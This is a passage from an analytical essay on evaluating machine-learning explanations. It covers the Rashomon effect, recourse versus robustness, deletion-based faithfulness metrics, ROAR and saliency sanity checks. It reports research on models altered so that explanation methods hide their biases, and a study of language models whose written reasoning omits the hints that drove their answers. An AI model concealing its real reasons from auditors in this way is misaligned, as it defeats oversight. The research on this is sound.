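Hancox-Li's main example of missing robustness is the Rashomon effect, Breiman's term for when very different models predict about equally well from the same data, as Hoadley also found with his scorecards. Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin examined a set of such models for the recidivism data associated with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race was more important in the models where criminal history was less important. A model in which race hardly matters therefore doesn't show that race is unimportant in the data.

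If two features are perfect copies, one model can use only the first and another only the second. The models will make identical predictions but have different importance scores. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about individuals. Predictive multiplicity gives loan applicants a more serious complaint, because one model may deny a loan that an equally accurate model would approve. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that earlier researchers called this a "crisis of justifiability".

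Whether a bank owes Ana an account of the models it didn't use depends on the audience, according to Hancox-Li. Experienced data scientists know that other models were available. Laypeople tend to hear an explanation as a justification, so giving them one explanation out of a hundred equally good ones would be "a form of miseducation". He suggests summarising how a feature's importance varies across the good models. That would help a regulator check whether the bank could have avoided relying on a particular feature. It would help Ana less if she plans to apply again, because the bank will still use the model it chose.

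The choice also creates a moral hazard, since an organisation can select whichever accurate model has the most acceptable explanation. Hancox-Li cites a study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who generated several explanations of one model that advised on bail. The explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well, but participants found those that left out race and gender much more acceptable. Rudin sees having many accurate models as an advantage, because an expert can choose one that fits her knowledge of the field without losing accuracy. Hancox-Li accepts this if there is an expert who puts reality before the organisation's convenience, but he doubts that expertise will usually narrow the choice to a single model.

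He begins the paper by saying that looking for one set of requirements for all explanations is probably "a fool's errand". He then defends a single requirement, that explanations shed light on patterns in the world, and says it applies across many purposes, contexts, audiences and models. A year later, he and Kumar objected to calling properties desirable without qualification. The two positions are compatible because the earlier paper ties robustness to a purpose.

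The papers differ more in their attitude to disagreement. In 2020 Hancox-Li treated conflicting explanations mainly as a sign that none of them had captured a real pattern, whereas Hancox-Li and Kumar recommend displays that show several interpretations. The earlier paper contains a warning about such displays. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let people explore different explanations of a model, most of the people did not trust the tool. That is a failure only if the tool deserved their trust.

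### Two customers on either side of a cut-off

Suppose another bank judges new and established customers differently. If an account is less than 24 months old, the customer gets 30 points plus 10 for every $1,000 of monthly income. Otherwise, she gets 80 points minus 20 for every $1,000 of monthly debt payments. The bank lends to anyone with at least 70 points.

Ben's account is 23 months old and Cara's is 25 months old. Both earn $3,000 and pay $1,000 on their debts. Both score 60, so the bank refuses them. The average customer earns $4,000, pays $500 on debts and scores 70 under either rule.

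An exact explanation keeps the account's age fixed and measures the effect of each customer's income and debts compared with the average. A smoothed explanation averages these effects over accounts up to a year younger or older.

| | Ben (23 months) | Cara (25 months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact score for income | −10 | 0 |
| Exact score for debts | 0 | −10 |
| Smoothed score for income | −5.4 | −4.6 |
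| Smoothed score for debts | −4.6 | −5.4 |

Between Ben and Cara, the exact scores change 12 times as much as the smoothed ones, so the smoothed explanation looks far better on a stability measure. But it wrongly attributes almost half of Ben's shortfall to his debts, which the bank ignored, and makes the same mistake about Cara's income. If each responded by closing half the gap in both features, earning $500 more and paying $250 less on debts, both would score 65 and the bank would refuse them again.

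SHAP itself does some smoothing if it treats account age as another feature to replace. If it compares Ben with customers who have average incomes and debts, half with new accounts and half with old ones, it gives his income a score of −7.5 and his debts −2.5.

Cara is clearly better off with the exact explanation. Ben is too, but only if he can raise his income within a month. After that, the bank will judge him by his debts, so if he spends three months finding a job that pays $4,000, he will still score 60. As well as his scores, he needs to know that the bank looked only at his income this time and will look only at his debts from next month.

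A regulator checking whether the bank gives its real reasons would reject the smoothed scores. She would also want to see the sudden change at 24 months, because it would prompt her to ask why the bank switches rules there. If the bank often records an account's age incorrectly by a month or two, the wrong rule may decide some applications. She could investigate by counting the customers near the cut-off, without smoothing anyone's explanation.

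The developer needs the exact scores for debugging. If the cut-off came from the training data rather than a policy, she would also want to know whether new and established customers really differ. She could retrain the model on fresh data and see whether a cut-off near 24 months reappears. This would test robustness in Hancox-Li's sense, and the sharp explanation could pass.

The bank has the best reason to prefer the smoothed explanation, because if Ben and Cara compared their letters, they would find nearly the same reasons and nothing to complain about. In this case, preferring stability serves the bank's interests and harms the applicants'.

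The conflict also arises in models without an artificial cut-off. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call a method recourse sensitive if its scores point people towards a change that would get them what they want, whenever such a change is within their reach. They prove, under mild conditions, that for any way of measuring what people want, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. A finite L implies continuity, so no recourse-sensitive method can have a finite L for that model either.

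Their illustration comes from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a Dutch rail card. Suppose a website accepts a photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let x be the background's brightness minus the person's, and let the model's output be x². If the background is much lighter than the person, the user should lighten it further, so x should get a positive score. If it is much darker, x should get a negative score. In between, either change would work.

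A continuous score that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in this middle range. A zero score implies that changing the background won't help, even though the user has two good options. When Fokkema and colleagues tried LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on a photograph of this kind, each method gave every pixel the same score, which is useless advice because brightening the whole picture leaves the contrast unchanged.

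They conclude that providing recourse matters more than robustness when people want recourse. Among other things, they suggest listing all the changes that would work instead of forcing them into one set of scores. Linear models like the one at Ana's original bank avoid the conflict when the aim is simply to get approved.

Another solution is to change the model. *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gets robust explanations without any change to the explanation method. The paper also proves that making SmoothGrad, which averages a model's sensitivities over noisy copies of the input, more robust can make its explanations less faithful. If Ben's bank wants customers like Ben and Cara to get similar explanations, it can phase in the debt rule gradually,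 which would also mean treating them similarly.

The same applies to changes over time. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes an applicant who learns that her low salary is the problem. She raises her income, but by then the lender has retrained its model and her credit score has become the main obstacle. In the paper's experiments, explanations of neural networks trained in standard ways often changed considerably after retraining on slightly different data. Training choices that hardly affected accuracy, such as a stronger penalty on large weights, made the explanations more stable. Applicants have good reason to want this stability, since they need time to act on what the lender tells them.

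### When the bank chooses the explanation

Researchers showed around 2020 that developers could exploit the freedom Hancox-Li worried about. Slack and colleagues designed models so that LIME and SHAP would not reveal their biases. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, altered trained models so that six explanation methods gave a sensitive feature such as gender much less importance, with little change in accuracy. The altered models could still be highly unfair, so a low importance score for gender is poor evidence that a model treats men and women fairly.

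*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to challenge its decision has little incentive to give her an explanation she could use. It can get a convenient explanation without tampering with its model, by choosing among explanation methods, settings, equally accurate models and sets of people to compare her with, and it can defend most of these choices as reasonable.

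For each person in a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different explanations of what would have changed a typical model's decision. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on the model. They argue that explanations of complex models are therefore unsuitable for holding a provider to account. An outside examiner who can query the model to check its explanations should ignore them and test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups.

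This is good advice for an examiner, but Ana can't query the model, and an average over groups won't tell her how to get a loan. The argument is also strongest when the bank can choose which question to answer, as well as the answer. If a regulator required every bank to state the smallest rise in income that, with everything else fixed, would have led to approval, Ana's original bank would have to say $800. It would have much less room to choose a convenient explanation, though it could still choose its model.

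A general demand for stability wouldn't restrict the bank in this way. The bank could pick a stable method because the results suited it, then apply that method to everyone. Ben's bank could even cite the demand as its reason for smoothing his scores.

### Recent defences of robustness

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, defend a stricter form of robustness. They argue that researchers usually can't check an explanation of an opaque model against a known correct answer, so consistency is in general the only available way to make it more trustworthy. Their first criterion applies to a single method. Write z for an input together with the model's output, and X(z) for its explanation. The method must satisfy two conditions:

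- If z₁ and z₂ are close, X(z₁) and X(z₂) must be close.
- If z₁ and z₂ are far apart, X(z₁) and X(z₂) must be far apart, with occasional exceptions.

What counts as close enough depends on the context. The second condition is a clear improvement on measuring stability alone. A method that gave every customer the same scores would have a perfect L of 0 but fail this condition. Schuster and Boge mention a real example, in which several kinds of pixel map looked strikingly similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random weights.

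Their other criterion is that methods with the same goal should agree about the same case, without also giving matching explanations for very different cases. Schuster and Boge consider both criteria necessary for trust, but not sufficient, and they accept that different purposes call for different kinds of explanation. They present no new experiments, and they acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that failing the criteria undermines trust. Nobody has yet established how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with an explanation being correct.

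The case of Ben and Cara casts doubt even on the claim of necessity. Their accounts differ in age by two months and they are otherwise identical, so they are close on any ordinary measure, and the exact explanation fails the first condition. Schuster and Boge allow the measure of distance to reflect what the inputs mean, so the exact explanation would pass if accounts on opposite sides of 24 months counted as far apart. But only someone who already knew the bank's rule would think to choose that measure. With an opaque model nobody knows the rule, so the test could reject a correct explanation.

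Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. They imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, that data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences unlike the training data, such as ones about male teachers, could show which interpretation is right.

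The example supports testing interpretations on cases where they make different predictions. It gives little support to testing for stability among similar inputs, because both interpretations fit every sentence that resembles the training data. Lee and colleagues say that both interpretations count as reproducible and that the only way to choose between them is by their different predictions. A robust model does not guarantee faithful explanations either. In experiments reported in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one training method could make image classifiers less vulnerable to misleading shortcuts while lowering a measure of their explanations' faithfulness.

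Lee and colleagues want claims about how the model works to be robust, and such a claim can hold everywhere even if the importance scores change abruptly. For example, "The bank judges newer customers by their income and older ones by their debts" is true for Ben, Cara and a customer whose account turns 24 months old tomorrow. That rule would be hard to discover from the smoothed scores alone.

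## Deletion tests: several measurements called faithfulness

Anyone who can read the rule at Ben's bank can see that his smoothed scores are wrong. With an opaque model, researchers need an indirect check, and they usually use deletion. They remove the features an explanation calls important, run the model again and see how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot. The test is easy to run because it needs no human participants and no correct answer to compare with. But researchers disagree about how to remove a feature, how many to remove and what change to look for, so they use many different formulas and call them all measures of faithfulness.

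### Keeping the evidence and removing it

Two of the best-known formulas come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues for models that process text. Its explanations are rationales, snippets of a text that support the model's output, but the formulas work for any selection of features. In both, s(x) is the score the model gives its output on the full input x, and R is the set of selected features.

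comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output depended on R. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is also good, because it means R alone nearly reproduces the output.

Suppose a bank's model gives Ana a 0.90 probability of default because of the low salary on her payslip (A), a missed card payment (B) and small deposits into her account (C). A researcher deletes one of these pieces of evidence by replacing it with an unremarkable value.

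| Evidence the model receives | Probability of default |
| --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 0.90 |
| A alone | 0.60 |
| B alone | 0.30 |
| A with C | 0.65 |
| B with C | 0.85 |

One explanation says that the payslip was the main reason, and another says it was the missed payment.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, the payslip | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
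| B, the missed payment | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 |

The payslip ranks first on sufficiency and the missed payment ranks first on comprehensiveness because the payslip and the deposits carry overlapping information about Ana's income. Adding the deposits to the missed payment raises the probability by 0.55, but adding them to the payslip raises it by only 0.05. The payslip alone therefore accounts for much of the prediction, but removing it changes little while the deposits remain, whereas nothing else in the file can substitute for the missed payment.

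Both results are correct. If Ana has time to dispute only one entry, she should start with the missed payment, because correcting it would lower her score to 0.65, while correcting the payslip would leave it at 0.85. An auditor who wants to know how high a score one piece of evidence can produce on its own should look at the payslip.

The same two formulas also distinguish the AND bank from the OR bank, which SHAP could not do. At the AND bank, an explanation that names only Ana's low income scores 1 on both measures, which is the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. At the OR bank it scores 0 on both, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency.

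The order of two explanations on comprehensiveness can also depend on how many features they name. If both explanations of Ana's 0.90 also mention the deposits, their order flips. Deleting the payslip and the deposits leaves only the missed payment and lowers the output by 0.60, while deleting the missed payment and the deposits lowers it by 0.30. So the missed payment looks more important than the payslip if the bank names one reason, but less important if it names two.

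Many researchers avoid choosing how many features to delete by deleting them one after another, in the order the explanation ranks them, and adding up the outputs after each deletion. A low total is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input, restores the features in order, and gives a better score when the output recovers early.

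deletion = Σᵢ s(x without the top i features)

insertion = Σᵢ s(the top i features alone)

If the probability with no evidence is 0, the order A, C, B has a deletion score of 0.85 + 0.30 + 0 = 1.15. The order B, C, A scores worse, at 0.65 + 0.60 + 0 = 1.25, even though deleting B first lowers the probability the most. Adding up the steps makes the question of how many features to delete less visible but doesn't answer it.

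### Treating the scores as predictions

Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies to explanations that give every feature a score. It treats those scores as predictions of what will happen when the input changes. If I is a random change to the input and φ the list of scores, the predicted fall in the output is φᵀI, which multiplies each feature's score by its change and adds up the results. Infidelity is the average squared error:

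infidelity(φ) = E[ ( φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]

When each piece of evidence counts as 1 if present and 0 if deleted, φᵀI is the total score of the evidence the researcher deletes. Suppose the deposits alone would give Ana a probability of 0.55, and the payslip and the missed payment together would give her 0.85. The table shows two scores for each piece of evidence, the fall in probability when it alone is deleted and its Shapley value.

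| Scores | A | B | C | Infidelity, deleting one at a time | Infidelity, deleting all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single deletions | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |

Each list scores perfectly on one version of the test. Shapley values always do so when the researcher deletes everything, because additivity means they sum to the full 0.90. By choosing which deletions to try, the researcher therefore chooses between the lists before looking at how the model behaves.

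In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can all conflict. They construct a model with four features and three explanations of one output, where each explanation scores best on exactly one of the three tests. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

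### ROAR and the retrained model

Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, as shuffling correlated features does. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this can badly distort the result. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that labels 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the original network had failed largely because the altered photographs were so unlike its training data.

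They therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). A researcher uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means the method was better at finding the informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, removing from 10% to 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each combination.

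Three popular methods did worse than chance, lowering accuracy less than removing random pixels did. After each method's top 90% of pixels were removed from ImageNet images, new networks still reached 68.20% accuracy with Integrated Gradients, 66.75% with a plain map of the network's sensitivities, and 70.38% with Guided Backprop. Two methods that combine scores from several noisy copies of an image did far better. Applied to the plain sensitivities, SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared scores, brought accuracy down to about 11%, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, brought it down to about 10%.

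The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this themselves, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that a conclusion about the retrained network might not hold for the original. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns which features matter for a model's accuracy, not for any particular prediction.

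Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. That seems reasonable, but unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the pixels were uninformative to it, because a retrained model can replace a deleted feature with a correlated one, as with Breiman's hepatitis variables. If a bank's model uses only the first of two identical income records, deleting that record and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, so a correct explanation appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues expect to detect such redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy is removed, and they recommend measuring at several levels of removal. This would show that the data contain copies, but not which copy the bank's model had used.

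Retraining creates a further problem because the deleted area can itself be a clue to the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole in a photograph suggests that the photograph showed a bird. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), several studies found that the new model learns to predict the class from the mask.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random results on three smaller image collections and traced them largely to negative scores. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts against the chosen class, usually because it is stronger evidence for another. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the strongly negative ones stay in the image, and a new network can learn from them.

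Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, and a result in their appendix fits this diagnosis. The table shows two of the methods they tested on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs that the network classifies with 66.65% accuracy when they are intact.

| Method | Accuracy with only the top 10% of pixels | Accuracy with only the bottom 10% |
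| --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 65.36% | 64.54% |
| VarGrad on Guided Backprop | 47.76% | 5.20% |

SmoothGrad does best if the aim is to keep accuracy high using the top pixels, and VarGrad does best if the aim is to lower accuracy by removing them. This is Ana's reversal in real data. SmoothGrad's bottom pixels are presumably the strongly negative ones, which would explain why they are almost as informative as its top pixels. A variance can't be negative, so VarGrad's bottom pixels are the ones it scores as irrelevant.

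Hooker and colleagues preferred removing the top pixels because it separated the methods more clearly than keeping them, which gave most methods similar scores. Clear separation is useful in a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures the right thing. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top pixels. They argue that ROAR rewards finding every feature relevant to the task, including ones the model never learned to use, while keeping the top features rewards finding those that influenced the model. They also adjust only the model's last layer instead of retraining all of it, which saves time and stays closer to the original model.

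Part of their evidence is circular. They expected Integrated Gradients to win because of its theoretical properties, and they count its wins on the small collections as evidence for their tests, so those wins can't also be evidence for Integrated Gradients. Still, the tests didn't guarantee that result, since Integrated Gradients did about as badly as random guessing on a larger network called SwinT.

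### What to put in the gap

Researchers who don't retrain still have to decide what replaces a deleted pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much this choice matters by applying more than 15 explanation methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They calculated deletion scores on over 2,000 images, changing only the replacement. The 11 replacements, called baselines, included random noise, a single colour, a local average and a version of the image that keeps only some of its spatial frequencies.

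The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the baseline. Picard and colleagues point out that someone could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

Rankings by insertion score were more stable for this network, but that isn't reassuring, because about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data. Insertion starts from an image with nothing in it, so methods may score well mainly by quickly making the image resemble the training data, whichever baseline is used. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy other researchers had proposed, didn't stabilise the rankings.

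This problem arises even with a linear model. At Ana's original bank, an applicant who earns $3,000 and has spent 20 years in her job gets 30 points for income and 40 for tenure. If deleting a feature means setting it to zero, a faithful explanation should rank tenure above income. If it means adding random noise of a fixed size, only the points per unit matter, so income has the larger effect, at 10 points per $1,000 against 2 per year. But if the bank recorded income in dollars instead of thousands, income would add only 0.01 points per unit, and tenure would have the larger effect. Picard and colleagues derive the general rule that the best order depends on each feature's weight multiplied by its value with a zero baseline, and on the weights alone with added noise.

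They want a baseline that removes information without producing unfamiliar images, but find that existing baselines do better at one only by doing worse at the other. Filling the deleted region with realistic scenery from a generative model doesn't solve this. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An explanation correctly highlights the snow, the researcher deletes it, and the generative model fills the region with more snow. The network's output hardly changes, so the correct explanation fails the test.

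Their own solution is to search for an image that reduces the activity in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, and use it as the blank. It achieved a better balance than the other baselines. This is a sensible way to define an empty input for a given network, but many people who want explanations don't want a comparison with an empty input. Ana wants to know how she differs from somebody the bank approved, so the right replacement for her income is an approved applicant's income, however much information it contains.

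### Do the measures agree in practice?

Conflicts in constructed examples might be rare in real data. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) looked for them in tables of the kind that banks use. Most of the team worked on AI at Capital One, a US bank, and one of them was Hancox-Li. They used one artificial dataset and four public ones, including German credit records, and trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. They then generated explanations with Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP, each with four baselines, and added random scores as a control. Finally, they ranked all the explanations by three measures:

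- Prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the k features with the highest scores and records how far the prediction moves.
- Ablation perturbs the features in order of importance and records how quickly the model's performance declines.
- Bottleneck distance treats all of a method's explanations as a geometric shape and measures how far it lies from the shapes other methods produce. Smaller is better.

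If all three measured the same thing well, the rankings would match. Barr and colleagues report little consensus and conclude that a practitioner would not know which explanations to choose. They suggest that the right measure may depend on the context, as it does for accuracy.

Their own results show more agreement than this conclusion suggests. On each of the five datasets, PGI and ablation gave the same top three explanations in the same order. Only bottleneck distance gave a different result, and there is little reason to call it a measure of faithfulness, because it scores explanations by how closely they resemble other explanations. Barr and colleagues admit that if most of the candidates were poor, it would probably favor a poor one. PGI and ablation, which both test the model's response, did disagree further down the rankings, but someone who only wanted the best explanation would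 have got the same one from either.

PGI had serious problems of its own. On a spam-detection dataset with 57 features, the best baseline for Integrated Gradients depended on k. Emails of the opposite class were the best baseline for k up to 11, a sample of the training data was best for k from 12 to 41, and median values were best for larger k. Barr and colleagues note that no theory determines which k to use.

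They also ran a test with a known answer. They started with exact explanations of a logistic regression and reassigned a growing share of them to the wrong cases. Any good measure should fall steadily as that share grows. Ablation did, but bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half the explanations were wrong, and PGI did not fall steadily.

PGI failed because adding noise to a feature in a logistic regression moves the log odds by an amount that depends on the feature's coefficient, not on whose record it is. After the explanations are reassigned, the same sets of features receive noise, but in different people's records, so the average movement in the log odds doesn't change. Although PGI measures changes in probability, which do vary somewhat from person to person, it could hardly have detected the mix-up. It may still be a fair measure of which inputs a model is sensitive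 to, but it is a poor way to check whether Ana's explanation is about her.

Other comparisons also found conflicts between faithfulness measures. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) reports that widely used measures favour different explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) concerns explanations that language models write in words. In that study, two faithfulness measures gave opposite results on 48% of the cases in one dataset, averaged over four models.

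### Eight criteria in one form

Shanklin and colleagues try to show exactly where such measures part ways. They write each one as a "faithfulness functional" with three parts:

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ( s(x), s(x′); e ) ], with x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The first part, ν, determines which altered inputs x′ to compare with the real input x. The assessment rule ℓ determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule 𝒜 combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing criteria in this form and prove that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

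| Criterion | Altered inputs | Result that counts as faithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | random changes | the scores predict the change in output |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features set to a baseline | larger total scores go with larger falls |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features deleted | the output falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | top features randomised step by step | the output falls early |
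| PGI | top features perturbed | the output moves in either direction |
| Sufficiency | only selected features kept | the output stays high |
| Insertion | top features restored step by step | the output recovers early |
| PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | all but the top features perturbed | the output stays put |

All of them average the results except faithfulness correlation, which calculates a correlation. The table shows some choices that are otherwise hidden. For example, a fall in the output raises both comprehensiveness and PGI, but a rise in the output raises only PGI. If deleting a feature raised Ana's probability of default, PGI would count the feature as important, but comprehensiveness would lower the explanation's score.

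### Rival concepts, an unfinished definition or faulty measurement

Shanklin and colleagues give three possible reasons why such criteria disagree. People might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. They might share a concept that is incompletely specified, so that each criterion fills in the missing details differently. Or they might agree on what to measure, and the criteria might disagree only because of measurement error. Measurement error calls for better engineering, but if the concept is incompletely specified, somebody has to say what the explanation is for.

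They favour incomplete specification, for three reasons. First, all eight criteria use the same standard for an explanation, the model's outputs on real and altered inputs, so the concepts aren't rivals. Second, each rewritten criterion reproduces the original exactly, so the criteria differ in what they define, not in how accurately they compute it. Third, an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores or selected words leaves that claim unspecified.

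The shared standard is partly a result of how Shanklin and colleagues set up the comparison. One of their conditions allows a criterion to use the model only through its outputs on the two inputs. This excludes from their table any test that looks inside the network, which is the kind of test someone would want if they believed an explanation is faithful only when the model's internal computation runs through the features it names. Shanklin and colleagues give this view as an example of a rival concept. They also leave out ROAR because it changes the model. Yet the dispute over ROAR looks like a conflict between concepts, since the two sides disagree about whether another network's success is evidence about the original. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of measures they study, and it should not be extended to others.

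The point about exact reproduction does not rule out measurement error, because different formulas can share a target. A mercury thermometer measures the expansion of a liquid and an electronic one measures electrical resistance. One could write down both quantities exactly, but both instruments would still be measuring temperature, each with its own errors. To rule out measurement error, one has to show that the criteria have no common target.

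The argument about claims does show this, at least for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. "The payslip alone produces most of the model's output" and "removing the payslip would change the model's output" are different claims about Ana, and the first is true while the second is nearly false. Better measurement won't make them agree. Somebody has to decide which claim the bank is making when it names the payslip as its reason.

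The argument is less convincing for baselines. Researchers who grey out part of a photograph and researchers who blur it usually both want to remove the information. If their rankings differ because the network reacts strangely to grey squares, that is a measurement error, and so is most of the fall to 0.5% that Hooker and colleagues found. In lending, using no income as the baseline answers a different question from using an approved applicant's income. Shanklin and colleagues concede that differences between baselines can be either measurement errors or differences in the question being asked.

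Some evidence also suggests that criteria agree more when they use the same comparisons. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applied three formulas to the same interventions on language models' written reasoning. For every intervention, each pair of formulas had a correlation of at least 0.67, and two ranked the results almost identically. This suggests that changing the formula often matters less than changing the comparison, but it is only one study, and it examined a different kind of explanation.

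Choosing a criterion is therefore partly an engineering problem and partly a decision about what to claim. Shanklin and colleagues say that the choice "cannot be treated as a neutral measurement decision", and they use US credit denial notices to show how the setting in which explanations are used can narrow it. A developer can pick whichever criterion helps her debug, but a bank that calls its explanations faithful because they pass a sufficiency test could leave out the one entry Ana most needed to check, and she would not know from the word "faithful" that it might be missing.

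The same problem affects the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 models questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it, and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. Three automatic classifiers judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, which Young counted as faithful. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%, the same search followed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first according to the panel and seventh according to Sonnet. The gap was widest for hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion, where the panel gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. The search counted any mention of the hint, while Young intended Sonnet to count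 only cases where the hint served as a reason for the answer. Whether a model mentioned the hint and whether it presented the hint as its reason can both have objective answers, so the results don't require Young's conclusion that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. A published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the classifier was meant to detect.

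## OpenXAI and the attempt to rank methods on one benchmark

A developer who has to choose a measure of faithfulness before she can choose an explanation method may prefer to let someone else choose the measure. She can do this by using a common benchmark, which fixes the datasets, models and measures for everyone. OpenXAI, which a group based mainly at Harvard released in 2022, is a benchmark of this kind for tabular data like the data banks hold. An earlier and much simpler test shows how hard it is to design even one check that suits every method.

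### Does the explanation depend on the model?

People often judge a map of an image's important pixels by whether it looks right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this is unreliable, because an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any model, produces maps that look very similar to some explanations. The researchers therefore tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and recomputed the map each time. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

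The plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it, passed. So did GradCAM, which measures sensitivity to a late layer instead of to the pixels. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the first test because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores was still similar, but the similarity disappeared almost immediately when the comparison also included the sign of each score.

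Adebayo and colleagues say their tests apply to any explanation method, but they justify the tests by the purpose an explanation serves, because a map that ignores a model's weights can't help anyone debug it. There is a good case for requiring everyone's explanations to depend on the model, because an explanation that would be the same whatever formula the bank used is no more useful to Ana than to a developer.

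Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the requirement but doubt that the experiments show Guided Backprop violates it. In a picture of a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map might too, so the two maps could match without any fault in the method.

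They built tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. In another, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the object relevant to each trained network's task, and its maps for trained networks looked different from its maps for a random network.

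Both results can be right. Guided Backprop's map of a simple photograph may not help a developer tell whether her network has learned anything, even if the same method helps her with a more cluttered one. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the task as well as the method. Yona and Greenfeld add that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tried pass on their tasks. They suggest asking which method works better for a given task.

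### What OpenXAI counts as a correct explanation

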